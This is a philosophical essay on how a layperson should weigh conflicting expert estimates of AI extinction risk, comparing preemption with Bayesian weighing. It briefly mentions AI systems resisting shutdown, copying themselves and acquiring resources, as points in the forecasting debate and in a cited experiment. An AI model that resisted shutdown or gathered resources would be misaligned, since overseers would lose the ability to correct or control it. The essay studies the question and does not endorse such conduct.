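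After several weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved far towards the other. The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent evaluators concluding that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, have closed only about one of the 20 percentage points between the groups.

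The groups were much closer about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and added large falls in population and very low well-being to the outcomes, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and how well societies would adapt before then. The groups also differed over what counts as good evidence. Worried participants were willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the one from instrumental convergence. Sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with prediction, and wanted very strong evidence before forecasting something that has never happened.

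The twenty-two participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they don't represent the whole field, and most of the sceptics were not AI researchers. They were also arguing about the AI of 2023. Still, the result suggests that the disagreement is not a misunderstanding that a few weeks of conversation would clear up. Similar differences appeared in the institute's 2026 panel, where some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The L.A. Times reports much the same reasoning from optimists, who point out that people have usually fixed dangerous problems as they emerged.

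### Three researchers

From here on, an invented example replaces the previous section's two researchers. A layperson asks three AI researchers about extinction risk. Researcher A says 1%, Researcher B says 10% and Researcher C says 50%. Among real researchers, Hinton gives a figure close to B's and Irving gives the same figure as C, while LeCun appears less worried than A.

The example leaves out the misunderstandings that make real estimates hard to compare. All three researchers are estimating the probability that AI will cause the death of every human being before 2100. Each has allowed for the different ways that the pace of AI progress and government policy might turn out. All three are experts in AI and know one another's arguments.

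The layperson cannot wait and see who was right. A thinks humanity will almost certainly still be here in 2100, and C thinks this is as likely as not, so humanity's survival would not prove C wrong.

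## What preemption requires when authorities contradict each other

Suppose the layperson accepts preemption, so that an authority's belief replaces her own reasons. She regards both Researcher A and Researcher C as authorities on extinction risk. Her own credence is 2%, because of the argument about the off switch. A's word gives her a reason to put the risk at 1%, and C's gives her a reason to put it at 50%. Each reason should replace her others, but she can't hold both credences. What she should do depends on which reasons an authority's word replaces, and on whether A and C remain authorities for her once they contradict each other.

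### If each authority's word replaces every other reason

In Zagzebski's formulation, the authority's belief replaces "my other reasons". When the layperson hears from C, A's estimate is one of her other reasons, so on a literal reading C's estimate replaces it too. If she hears A first, she moves from 2% to 1% and then, after hearing C, to 50%, but if she hears C first, she ends up at 1%. She could hear all three researchers in six different orders, and each estimate comes last in two of them. Her final belief would therefore depend on the order in which she reads three interviews, which is not evidence about extinction. If she hears A and C together, in a debate, she can't comply, because she would have to replace each one's estimate with the other's.

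Grundmann wants her to leave out the off-switch argument because an expert has probably considered it already and weighed it with more skill. But the three researchers know one another's arguments, so C has already considered whatever led A to 1%, and A has considered whatever led C to 50%. If weighing her own argument alongside C's verdict is double-counting, then weighing A's verdict alongside C's seems to be double-counting too. The two cases differ only in skill, since she has good reason to think that C judges the evidence better than she does, but no reason to think that C judges it better than A does. Grundmann's argument supports replacing the reasons of someone less competent, but it gives no guidance when the experts are equally competent.

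Zagzebski has no rule for this situation. Writing about disagreement in general, she says she offers no formula for resolving it and describes it as a dilemma within each conscientious person's mind. Each person has to decide which beliefs to keep and which she might give up. A layperson who trusts both A and C could therefore keep whichever estimate survived her own reflection, but it is unclear what she could draw on when reflecting. If she may use her own thoughts about AI, the off-switch argument counts again, and if she may not, she has only reasons about the source.

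Zagzebski also thinks that communities can have authority, and her condition for believing what a community believes is the same as for believing an individual authority. If AI researchers had a collective view about extinction, the layperson could adopt it and ignore the disagreement between A and C. But it is hard to say what that view would be. The median in the AI Impacts survey summarizes individual answers and is not something the respondents believe as a group. AI researchers also have no office that settles their collective view, as a church can have for its doctrine. Jäger treats the relation between a group's authority and that of its members as an open question.

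The layperson would also have to choose a community. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that members of cults and white supremacist groups can pass Zagzebski's test, because they reflect using beliefs the group gave them. The more insular the group, the more easily its beliefs survive. Something milder could happen with AI. Someone who learned about the subject on a forum where 50% is an ordinary estimate may conscientiously judge that C should be believed, and someone who learned about it from C's critics may choose A. Jäger answers that a real authority must be better placed to know, whatever the followers think, but he admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong authorities.

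### If each authority's word replaces only her own reasons

Grundmann avoids the contradiction by letting an authority's word replace only the layperson's domain-specific reasons, meaning those that belong to the expert's own line of inquiry. The off-switch argument is one of these, so it stays excluded. The disagreement between A and C is a fact about who believes what, which Grundmann calls social evidence, so the layperson may count each expert's dissent against the other.

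Social evidence works best when it is lopsided. Grundmann's standard case is one expert whose view most of the relevant experts reject, which gives a layperson good reason to reject it too. He even allows a crowd of laypeople to outweigh an expert. Suppose 1,000 people, each right slightly more than half the time, do a calculation independently and all get the same answer. Their agreement outweighs a dissenting expert who is right 90% of the time. If each person is right 51% of the time, 55 people would be enough, because the odds that the expert is right are 9 to 1 and (0.51/0.49)⁵⁵ is slightly more than 9. This doesn't apply to public opinion about AI, because people who have watched the same films and read the same headlines haven't judged independently.

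Between A and C, neither estimate has a majority. If the layperson adds Researcher B, who says 10%, two of the three researchers reject each estimate. The AI Impacts survey helps a little more. Only 26% of respondents put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or higher, which counts against C. But 51% put it at 10% or higher, which is only a bare majority for a risk at or above B's figure.

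The layperson still has to weigh A's word against C's, perhaps by choosing between them or averaging. Preemption includes no rule for this, and Lackey argues that it makes choosing an unreliable authority more harmful, because the chosen authority's word replaces all the layperson's evidence on the topic. But experts who disagree about one question often disagree about related questions too, which leaves her few undisputed claims to judge them by.

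When experts disagree, excluding her own reasons can also lower a layperson's expected accuracy, which it doesn't do with a single expert. Suppose two experts each get 90 of 100 yes/no questions right, the layperson gets 60 right, and all their errors are independent. The experts are both right on 81 questions, both wrong on 1, and divided on 18. If she follows them where they agree and tosses a coin where they don't, she can expect to score 81 + 9 = 90, the same as if she had followed one of them throughout. If she breaks the ties with her own judgment, which is right 60% of the time, she can expect 81 + 10.8 = 91.8. The track-record argument then favours using her own reasons where the experts disagree.

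A preemptionist can reply that questions which divide experts are probably harder than average, and a layperson may do worse than chance on them. If she is right on only 40% of the 18 questions, her expected score drops to 88.2. Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth for extinction risk, because no one has a track record on such questions.

### If disagreement removes their authority

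Perhaps A and C cease to be authorities on this question until they settle it. Lackey sets out an argument that could support this, though she uses it to introduce a problem and doesn't endorse its sceptical conclusion. If two experts regard each other as equally likely to be mistaken, neither has a good reason to prefer her own belief. It is then irrational for either to keep that belief, and an irrationally held belief is not knowledge. If expertise requires knowledge, there are no experts on questions that divide equally competent people.

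Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, reaches a similar verdict about the people who disagree. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither is drunk or tired. Grundmann thinks both should suspend judgment, including the one who calculated correctly, because each friend's answer is a sign that the other may have made a mistake. By the same reasoning, if A and C are equally competent and have heard all the same arguments, both should be less confident in their estimates than they are. Elsewhere Grundmann allows experts to persist when each has insights or evidence that the other doesn't share, which may be common in real controversies but is less likely in the restaurant example.

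In Grundmann's red lamp example, the look of the widgets would count as evidence again if someone showed that Fred's colleague had lied. By analogy, if A and C cancel each other's authority, nothing excludes the off-switch argument any longer, and the layperson could go back to 2%. That would be a strange result, because she would have moved to 50% if both researchers had said 50%, but since one of them said 1%, she returns to the estimate she held before hearing from either.

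The lamp is probably the wrong comparison. Grundmann also describes Judith, who does a calculation perfectly and then learns that she has very likely made a mistake because of a drug that impairs her thinking. She should stop relying on her answer. *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Grundmann 2026) bases preemption on this kind of higher-order defeat, in which someone gets evidence that she has handled her other evidence badly. If two mathematicians disagreed about Judith's calculation, she would still have reason to distrust her own answer. Similarly, the layperson can't assess the technical arguments whether or not A and C agree.

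Jan Constantin and Grundmann take an authority's belief as a reason to think that someone has evaluated the layperson's evidence better than she could. When two authorities conflict, she can't tell whose evaluation is right, but she can still think that both are better than hers. She therefore shouldn't rely on her own reasons, and she has no basis for adopting one authority's view over the other's. Constantin and Grundmann conclude that she should suspend judgment, even if she knows that most authorities agree on an answer but doesn't know which one. Her suspending judgment therefore doesn't imply that the field can't answer the question.

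They have in mind an idealized conflict in which the two authorities' credences are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides. They concede that splitting the difference may seem more appropriate when the distances are unequal, and they leave such cases open. The conflict between A and C is one of these cases, because A's credence is 0.49 away from 0.5 and C's is exactly 0.5.

The size of the gap is also a difficulty for preemption, which assumes that the evidence doesn't permit several equally rational answers. When two competent people who know the same arguments say 1% and 50%, the layperson has some reason to suspect that the evidence does permit several. Constantin and Grundmann reply that she would also need evidence that her own credence is within the permitted range. She would have none for most technical questions, but here her 2% is between two experts' estimates. That gives the number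 some support, but not her reasoning, since A and C might both find the off-switch argument worthless and consider 2% reasonable on other grounds.

### Whether "machines have no desires" is an own reason

Grundmann's boundary between the reasons that drop out and those that stay is easy to draw for pills and widgets. It is harder to draw for the common thought that AI won't turn against people because machines have no desires.

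Someone who says this may be making a claim about how trained systems behave, for instance that they never pursue goals across a series of steps. That is a question for AI researchers, who can test it with experiments. For a layperson, the claim is one of their own reasons, and under preemption they must give it no weight against C's estimate of 50%.

She might instead be making a point about the concept of desire, which she thinks applies only to creatures with feelings. Grundmann lets laypeople use conceptual points. In one of his examples, AI researchers claim that some piece of knowledge has turned out to be false, and a layperson can reject the claim because nothing false is knowledge. But C can accept her point about desire without changing the estimate. C worries that a system might prevent people from switching it off because it could not otherwise finish its task. This worry does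 not require the system to have feelings, just as a chess program does not need feelings to protect its queen.

She could also use the thought to criticize C, arguing that anyone who fears machines must be confused about what machines are. But she would then be judging C by her own view of the question, which Grundmann rules out, even though her argument seems to be about C's reliability. Likewise, however red the widgets look, their color isn't evidence that the colleague lied about the lamp.

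Suppose, finally, that A says machines have no desires. A can assess the claim, so A's acceptance of it is a reason about the source that the layperson may set against C. The claim therefore counts when she reports it from A, but not when it is only her own opinion. This distinction works here if she is honest with herself about where the thought came from. It is harder to apply to someone who read A's interview years ago and now remembers the argument as common sense.

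### Belief and probability

Zagzebski states preemption in terms of plain belief, where a person can believe something, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. A disbelieves that AI will cause human extinction, and B, at 10%, probably does too. C, at exactly 50%, seems to be suspending judgment. A and B would then count as agreeing, although B thinks extinction is ten times as likely as A does. That difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

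Preemptionists can state the view for credences instead. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, gives the example of an authority whose credence in some claim is 0.78, which the layperson should adopt unchanged. But conflict then becomes almost universal because, as Jäger notes, any difference between two credences is strictly a disagreement. Two doctors who put a patient's chance of recovery at 90% and 91% agree by any ordinary standard, but the patient can't adopt both figures. A preemptionist could treat close estimates as the same, which would help the patient but not the layperson who has heard from A and C.

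Jäger's main objection to preemption, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), is that it gives especially bad results when the layperson and the authority already share a belief, or when their attitudes are both positive or both negative but differ in strength. The layperson at 2% and A at 1% are both nearly sure that humanity will survive AI. Under preemption she must stop basing her confidence on the off-switch argument and base it on A's word alone. Yet A's agreement seems, if anything, to be a sign that her argument was good. Jäger objects that this detaches a belief from its proper grounds. He would rather authorities helped people see how much their own reasons weigh, as Socrates did, so that they understand the subject better.

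Conflict between authorities makes the difficulty worse, because a layperson who has based her 1% entirely on A's word has nothing to fall back on when she learns that C disagrees. Grundmann answers worries about agreement by saying that relying on the expert is still safer, since a layperson can be right by accident or for incompetent reasons. Here, A's similar number doesn't show that A endorses her argument. A may have no faith in the off switch and think that AI is fairly safe because progress will be slow.

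### Whether anyone is an authority on extinction

So far A and C have counted as authorities because they are experts in AI. Keren's *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) distinguishes authority from expertise. Expertise covers a broad field, while authority on a particular question depends on how well founded the person's belief about that question is. Expertise doesn't depend on this, so C could be among the best machine learning researchers alive and still have no authority on extinction.

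The distinction matters because an extinction estimate combines answers to several questions. Suppose C reached 50% by giving a 90% chance that someone builds superhuman AI before 2100, an 80% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 70% chance that everyone dies as a result (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%). C's research bears most directly on loss of control. Whether an AI that had escaped control would kill everyone depends partly on its resources and on how governments and armies respond, and training neural networks doesn't prepare C to judge that. If the layperson accepts C's first two figures but puts the third at 10%, her estimate is about 7%. Preemption would permit this if C has no authority on the third question, though that wouldn't make her 10% a good estimate.

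Checking whether C's estimate is well founded is awkward, as Keren recognizes. Believing someone on authority should spare a layperson from examining the grounds for a belief, but she may have to examine them to find out whether the person has authority. The indirect evidence is not encouraging, since even Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, sees little reason to consider its forecasts highly reliable.

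Geoffrey Hinton said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. Grundmann points out that a layperson cannot accept a statement on an expert's authority if it would undermine her trust in that authority. If she believes Hinton that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, she can't also let his 10% replace her own reasons. She can consistently accept on his authority that nobody knows how, because an expert can know the limits of a field without being able to forecast the end of humanity.

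One of the three researchers may still be an authority on extinction, with a well-founded estimate that a layperson can't recognize. But a layperson needs a reason to treat someone as an authority, and here her reasons are weak. Grundmann says in a footnote that when the evidence of expertise is weak, an expert's word may defeat the layperson's reasons only partially, and she may sometimes reject a judgment simply because it is outrageous.

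For AI risk, that concession gives up much of what preemption was meant to achieve. If the off-switch argument keeps some weight, the layperson has to decide how much, a problem that defenders of the total-evidence view also face. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticizes several softened versions of preemption on related grounds, and argues that some of them can't explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. The concession is still right for this subject, because giving the argument no weight would require more confidence in A or C than the layperson can justify.

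### Deferring to what the researchers share

Authorities who contradict each other can still agree on some things. All three researchers think the risk is at least 1% and at most 50%. The layperson can accept both limits without deciding whom to believe, as long as at least one of the three is an authority on the matter. Preemption would require her to change her mind if she had concluded from the off-switch argument that there was no risk, but it gives her no reason to prefer 2% to 40%.

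Even the lower limit of 1% matters, because a 1% chance that about 8 billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify a good deal of prevention. But if all three estimates are guesses, agreement that the risk is at least 1% is weaker evidence than it looks, since it may reflect only a shared reluctance to say zero.

Researchers may also agree about which questions matter, and a layperson can defer to them on that even when they disagree about the answers. Lackey reports the philosopher Alvin Goldman's distinction between a field's primary questions and secondary questions about the evidence and arguments that bear on them. People who disagree about the morality of abortion mostly accept that it matters whether a fetus is a person and what rights the mother has. Similarly, A and C could agree that the risk depends on whether AI systems will resist being switched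 off and on how quickly their abilities grow. The worried and sceptical forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 did something similar when they looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts.

The limit of 1% no longer holds when more experts are included. Field attributes an estimate of "effectively zero" to Yann LeCun. If LeCun meant exactly zero, the layperson could object without knowing any computer science. By the rules of probability, updating on evidence can never raise a credence of zero, since any number multiplied by zero is zero. A credence of zero is much too certain for a forecast about the rest of the century. Grundmann would let her use this objection because it comes from outside AI research.

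"Effectively zero" more naturally means a tiny probability, such as one in a million, and the objection doesn't apply to that. Adding an expert with that estimate to the three would reduce the shared lower limit by a factor of 10,000. The layperson could still say that the risk is above zero, but that would be true whether it was one in a million or 99%. To keep the limit at 1%, she would need a reason to exclude LeCun as a source, and an obvious one is that he is outnumbered. However, the sceptics in the 2023 exercise gave a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, so a limit of 1% would exclude at least half of them too. Most of those sceptics were not AI researchers, and whether that disqualifies them depends on what kind of expertise the question of extinction requires.

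## What the total-evidence view requires when experts disagree

Preemptionists have no rule for weighing Researcher A's 1% against Researcher C's 50%. The total-evidence view already tells the layperson to weigh expert opinions, so the conflict produces no contradiction. She can take account of two experts who disagree without believing both, as she could with two witnesses. The hard part is deciding how much each estimate should change her view. Bayesian probability theory provides an exact method, but for the three researchers its answer ranges from 0.1% to 92%, depending on what they believed before they studied the question.

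### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks laypeople should always treat experts as advisers, never as authorities in the preemptionist's sense. Her example is the expert witness. The prosecution and the defence often call competing experts, and the jurors weigh their testimony along with the rest of the evidence. If the jurors had to believe whatever an expert told them, there would be little point in having a jury.

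Advisers need to be reliable and able to explain their judgments. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose colleague has read a patient's scans and told her only that the patient has pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to the patient. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda may well know it is, but Lackey thinks she should not flatly assert it because she can't answer questions about it. Similarly, a researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 50% but can't say why would be a poor adviser, even if the estimate was good.

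On this model, disagreement is less of a threat. Lackey argues that a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains the issues better or listens to her concerns. This is of limited help, since an expert can explain a bad forecast clearly. Lackey's other point, that two experts who disagree give the layperson more evidence to weigh, is more useful here. If A expects slow progress and C expects AI to be hard to control, the layperson at least learns what their estimates depend on.

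### Dormandy's criticism of preemption

Katherine Dormandy criticizes preemption by considering people who already agree with the authority. Suppose a hiker has read about alpine flowers and thinks the purple ones in a meadow are Bavarian gentians. Her guide, a botanist, says they are.

If the hiker now relies on the botanist's word alone, she gives up the extra support of her reading. Dormandy thinks this is a real loss, at least if the hiker is a reasonably informed amateur and the subject isn't beyond her. Her belief also becomes less stable. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, a hiker who kept her reading as a reason still has some support. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) includes this loss of one's own grounds among the classic objections to preemption.

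However, Dormandy agrees with Grundmann that laypeople's reasons have no force against a genuine authority. If such a reason keeps some force, she thinks the speaker is only a better-informed adviser, as a supervisor might be to an advanced doctoral student. This is plausible when a layperson consults one botanist. But A's and C's estimates are reasons against each other, and they can't each deprive the other of all force. So it seems that A and C are not both authorities in Dormandy's sense, and that a layperson who can't tell which one is an authority has to weigh both estimates.

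Lange proposes a similar rule for people who rely on AI outputs. A user should withhold or reconsider deference if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if she has evidence that the system plausibly didn't take into account. The rule specifies when she should start weighing the two sides but not how much weight to give each.

### Weighing with Bayes' theorem

Bayesians treat an expert's estimate like any other evidence. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1/9. By Bayes' theorem, the layperson should multiply her odds of extinction by the probability that the expert would give this estimate if extinction is coming, divided by the probability that the expert would give it if extinction is not coming.

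Hardly anyone has such probabilities. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) give the example of being introduced to a professor from a distant university. Nobody has prior expectations about the opinions of someone they have just met. The paper accepts Bayes' theorem as the correct standard but offers a shortcut for people who can't apply it in full.

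One of their examples concerns friends in Southern California who are planning a day at the beach. It is sunny there 80% of the time, so each of them would put the chance of sun at 80% without seeing a forecast. If one friend then says 80%, the others have learned nothing. If she says 95%, she has presumably seen something encouraging. An estimate is therefore evidence only to the extent that it differs from where the person started, and its strength is the person's odds divided by the person's starting odds. When people have gathered their evidence separately, these ratios multiply:

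new odds = layperson's odds × (A's odds ÷ A's starting odds) × (B's odds ÷ B's starting odds) × (C's odds ÷ C's starting odds)

If there is only one expert, and the expert and the layperson started from the same credence, the starting odds cancel and the layperson ends up with exactly the expert's estimate, the same result as under preemption. With more experts, the starting odds no longer cancel. The table assumes that the layperson and all three researchers began with the same credence, and that each researcher then studied the question separately.

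| Shared starting probability | A's 1% multiplies the odds by | B's 10% multiplies the odds by | C's 50% multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 11 | 99 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 10% | 1/11 | 1 | 9 | 1 to 11 | 8% |
| 50% | 1/99 | 1/9 | 1 | 1 to 891 | 0.1% |

In the top row, everyone starts at odds of 1/99. A's odds are still 1/99, so A's estimate changes nothing. B's odds are 1/9, which is 11 times the starting odds, and C's are even, which is 99 times the starting odds. The layperson's new odds are 1/99 × 1 × 11 × 99 = 11.

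### Why the result is so extreme and so unstable

No researcher gave an estimate above 50%, yet the layperson who started at 1% ends at 92%. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and defend it with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug, and an equally qualified colleague who worked it out independently is 96% confident in the same dose. The doctor should now be more than 97% confident, because a second person has checked the answer and agrees. Averaging would instead make the doctor slightly less confident. In the top row, B and C have likewise each found separate grounds for concern, and the layperson combines them. In the bottom row, A and B have each found separate grounds for reassurance, so the layperson ends up below A's estimate.

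The result varies so much because the calculation multiplies by the starting odds once, for the layperson, and divides by them three times, once for each expert. The final odds are therefore the product of the three experts' odds divided by the square of the starting odds. Raising the starting probability from 1% to 10% multiplies the starting odds by 11 and divides the final odds by 121.

Strangely, this means that the lower the probability everyone started with, the higher the layperson's final probability will be, given the same three estimates. Suppose the layperson starts at 0.1%, reasoning that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and the researchers started there too. Then even A's 1% is alarming, because A's odds have risen tenfold. After taking all three estimates into account, the layperson would finish at 99.9%.

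Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, mention several ways to learn someone's starting probability. The person may state it, the field may have a conventional one, or the listener may have reason to think that they both began with similar views. A layperson could ask A, B and C what they believed before they studied AI risk, but the experts may never have had a number in mind. AI researchers also have no conventional starting probability for human extinction.

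She might try a default of 50%, reasoning that extinction either happens or doesn't. Easwaran and colleagues point out that such a default depends on how one divides the possibilities. If she distinguishes extinction, survival with control of AI, and survival without it, the same reasoning gives extinction one chance in three, and her final probability rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.

She could also multiply the experts' odds together without dividing anything out. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that this can amount to blending her own starting view with the experts', which they think may be sensible if the experts' first impressions reflect some insight. But it also makes 50% the neutral point, so B's 10% would count as strong evidence that humanity is safe, which may be the opposite of what B meant.

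### Shared arguments and shared influences

The table also assumes that the three researchers have separate evidence, but they don't, because they know one another's arguments. They may still judge those arguments independently.

Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who study the same data and each put the chance of rain at 55%. Both are certain that the data support either 60% or 40%, and each is 75% confident that the higher figure is right. Multiplying their odds of rain would give about 60%. Easwaran and colleagues instead multiply their odds that the higher figure is right, which makes that figure 90% likely and gives rain a probability of 58%. With this method, the chance of rain would never exceed 60%, however many meteorologists agreed. Pettigrew and Weisberg similarly argue that multiplication works for opinions about how biased a coin is, but that a slightly adjusted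 average is better for opinions about whether the next toss will be heads.

Human extinction is more like the next toss. Suppose the three researchers agree that their shared evidence supports either no risk at all or a 60% risk. A, whose estimate is 1%, then gives the 60% figure one chance in 60, while B gives it one in 6 and C gives it five in 6. If the layperson multiplies these opinions, she ends with a risk of 59% if she started at 1%, 18% if she started at 10%, and 0.04% if she started at 50%. The 60% ceiling rules out 92%, but her answer still depends heavily on where she started.

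The researchers' judgments may not be independent either. People who had the same teachers, work in the same offices and argue with the same friends tend to find the same considerations convincing. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey, for instance, came from a single fellowship programme. Alvin Goldman observed that a person who repeats someone else's view indiscriminately adds no evidence for it. Worsnip reports Lackey's reply that experts rarely do this. They check some of one another's work and decide what is worth passing on, so a second expert normally adds some evidence.

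It is harder to say how much a second expert adds. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving partly dependent people fractional weights, so that five people whose opinions are worth three independent ones would each get a weight of three-fifths. The weight is an exponent in the formula, so if B and C together count as one source, each gets a weight of one half, and the layperson takes the square root of each of their multipliers. With a starting probability of 1%, B and C together then multiply her odds by √11 × √99 = 33, instead of the earlier 1,089.

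| Shared starting probability | Three separate sources | B and C counted as one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 25% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A layperson who started at 1% would go from near-certainty of extinction to thinking it unlikely, just because she learned that B and C had formed their views together. Her starting point also matters less, because she divides out less of it. If all three researchers counted as a single source, with a weight of one-third each, the starting odds would cancel. She would in effect be averaging their estimates, and would arrive at 9.4% from any starting point.

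Half weights are only a rough correction. B's and C's estimates differ by 40 percentage points, so neither can have simply copied the other. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlated opinions in general.

### 241 language models

Dependence is easiest to see in an extreme case, such as the answers of language models. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

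Suppose a layperson is impressed that so many models agree. She starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe, the researchers' median in 2023, and treats each model as a separate expert who also started at 5% and now estimates 10%. Each answer roughly doubles her odds. After ten models she would be about 99% sure of catastrophe, and after all 241 her odds would be around 10⁷⁷ to 1. If everyone had started at 20%, the same answers would have made her almost certain that there would be no catastrophe.

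Both conclusions are absurd, because these are not 241 separate findings. Kauk says the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts, and the choices developers made in aligning the models. In 18% of cases the explanation referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the models are repeating what people have already written, their answers give almost no new evidence to a layperson who has read the AI Impacts survey.

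There is some evidence that the models are not only repeating it. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether more capable models might be drawing on some knowledge of their own abilities, but the study can't show this, and price is only a crude measure of capability. Newer models also agree with each other more than older ones do, but this could simply be because they share more training data. Even on the most generous reading of these results, the 241 models should count as far fewer than 241 experts.

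Researchers are much more independent than this, since they run their own experiments and argue with one another. But they also read the same surveys, and someone who says 10% because everyone quotes that figure adds little evidence beyond the original estimates.

### When the layperson's own reasons count again

On the total-evidence view, the off-switch argument always counts as evidence, but how much it matters depends on what the experts say. Suppose the layperson and the researchers all started at 10%, and the argument has since lowered her credence to 2%. A friend who also started at 10% has read about instrumental convergence and is now at 40%. She and her friend both listen to the three researchers and treat them as separate sources.

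A's estimate divides the listeners' odds by 11, B's leaves them unchanged, and C's multiplies them by 9. Together they multiply the odds by 9/11, or about 0.8, which takes the layperson from 2% to 1.6% and her friend from 40% to 35%. Because the experts' estimates nearly cancel out, where the two listeners end up depends almost entirely on their own reasons. If all three researchers had said 50%, each would have multiplied the listeners' odds by 9, for a total factor of 729. The layperson would have ended at 94% and her friend at 99.8%, so what they had thought beforehand would have made little difference.

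But whether the experts cancel out depends on the probabilities they started from. If the researchers had all started at 1%, none of them would have become less worried, and together they would multiply the layperson's odds by 1,089, raising her probability from 2% to 96%. The off-switch argument would then hardly matter. So she can't tell from the spread of the estimates alone that the experts cancel out.

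Critics will also accuse her of double counting, since the researchers have presumably already allowed for the off switch. And her own reasons aren't any better just because they have more influence. Their quality depends on whether lay reasoning about AI is any good.

### Whether a layperson can weigh at all

Lackey considers the objection that laypeople are often too ignorant to treat expert testimony as advice. A juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue cannot evaluate what a forensic scientist says about it. John Hardwig has argued that relying on experts is necessarily blind in this sense. Lackey answers that the juror may still have plenty of evidence about the scientist's reliability, and may give the testimony so much weight that she is almost bound to believe it.

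This works when the juror hears from one forensic scientist, because she only has to know that the testimony outweighs anything she could think of herself. When A and C disagree, she has to compare the strength of their testimony, and she can't do that just from evidence that both are competent. She would also have to estimate each expert's initial view and how much they influenced each other. Worsnip's warning about overconfidence applies to these estimates too.

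I think the best reply is that she can't avoid assigning weights. If she ignores C as an alarmist, she has given C a weight of zero. If she counts the three researchers equally, she has decided that they are equally reliable and independent. Someone who goes by the number of people on each side has assumed that none of them are repeating one another. Even a layperson who adopts one expert's estimate without thought has carelessly weighed the others.

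Weighing the evidence roughly can still rule out some mistakes. She needs no formula to see that many language models giving the same answer shouldn't count as many independent witnesses, or that B's and C's opinions count for less if they learned the subject together. She can also ask each researcher whether studying AI made them more or less worried, which would tell her the direction of each shift but not its size. That won't let her choose reliably between 8% and 92%, and she would be unwise to trust either figure merely because she had calculated it correctly.

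## Choosing one expert to believe

A layperson who picked one researcher and adopted that researcher's estimate would have little arithmetic to do. But she would need a good reason for her choice, and she can't get one by working out who is right about AI. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can justifiably trust one of two rival experts more than the other while remaining a novice. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

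Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between rival experts: the arguments they exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who certify expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right things to look at, but argues that a novice who is truly at a loss can't use them, because judging them properly requires the expertise she lacks.

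Suppose the layperson investigates researchers A and C, who both have doctorates in machine learning. A works at an AI company and owns shares in it, while C runs a charity that studies how to keep AI under control.

### The arguments they exchange

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a layperson will also find it hard to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. If C cites an experiment in which a model resisted being switched off, and A replies that the experiment was unrealistic, the layperson can't tell whether A is right.

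She can still watch how the experts answer each other. If C rebuts each of A's arguments and A leaves C's unanswered, Goldman thinks she has some evidence that C knows the subject better and is therefore more likely to be right. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

This test could count against the researcher she agrees with. She shares A's confidence in the off switch, but she can notice if A never responds to the point that a system has a reason to prevent people from using the switch. However, A and C already know each other's arguments, so both probably have replies ready. Levy adds that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who has no skill in debating.

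A public debate may do little to show a layperson which expert to believe. In Toronto in June 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and the sceptics won over a few percent of the audience. The sceptics may have had better arguments or been better debaters, and a layperson watching could not easily have told which.

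### Which credentials count

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement among experts. A university awards a doctorate when its examiners are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A layperson can check a degree in minutes, but A and C have the same one, so the degree doesn't help in choosing between them. Leading researchers with the same honours also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio now warn about extinction, while LeCun thinks the danger is overblown.

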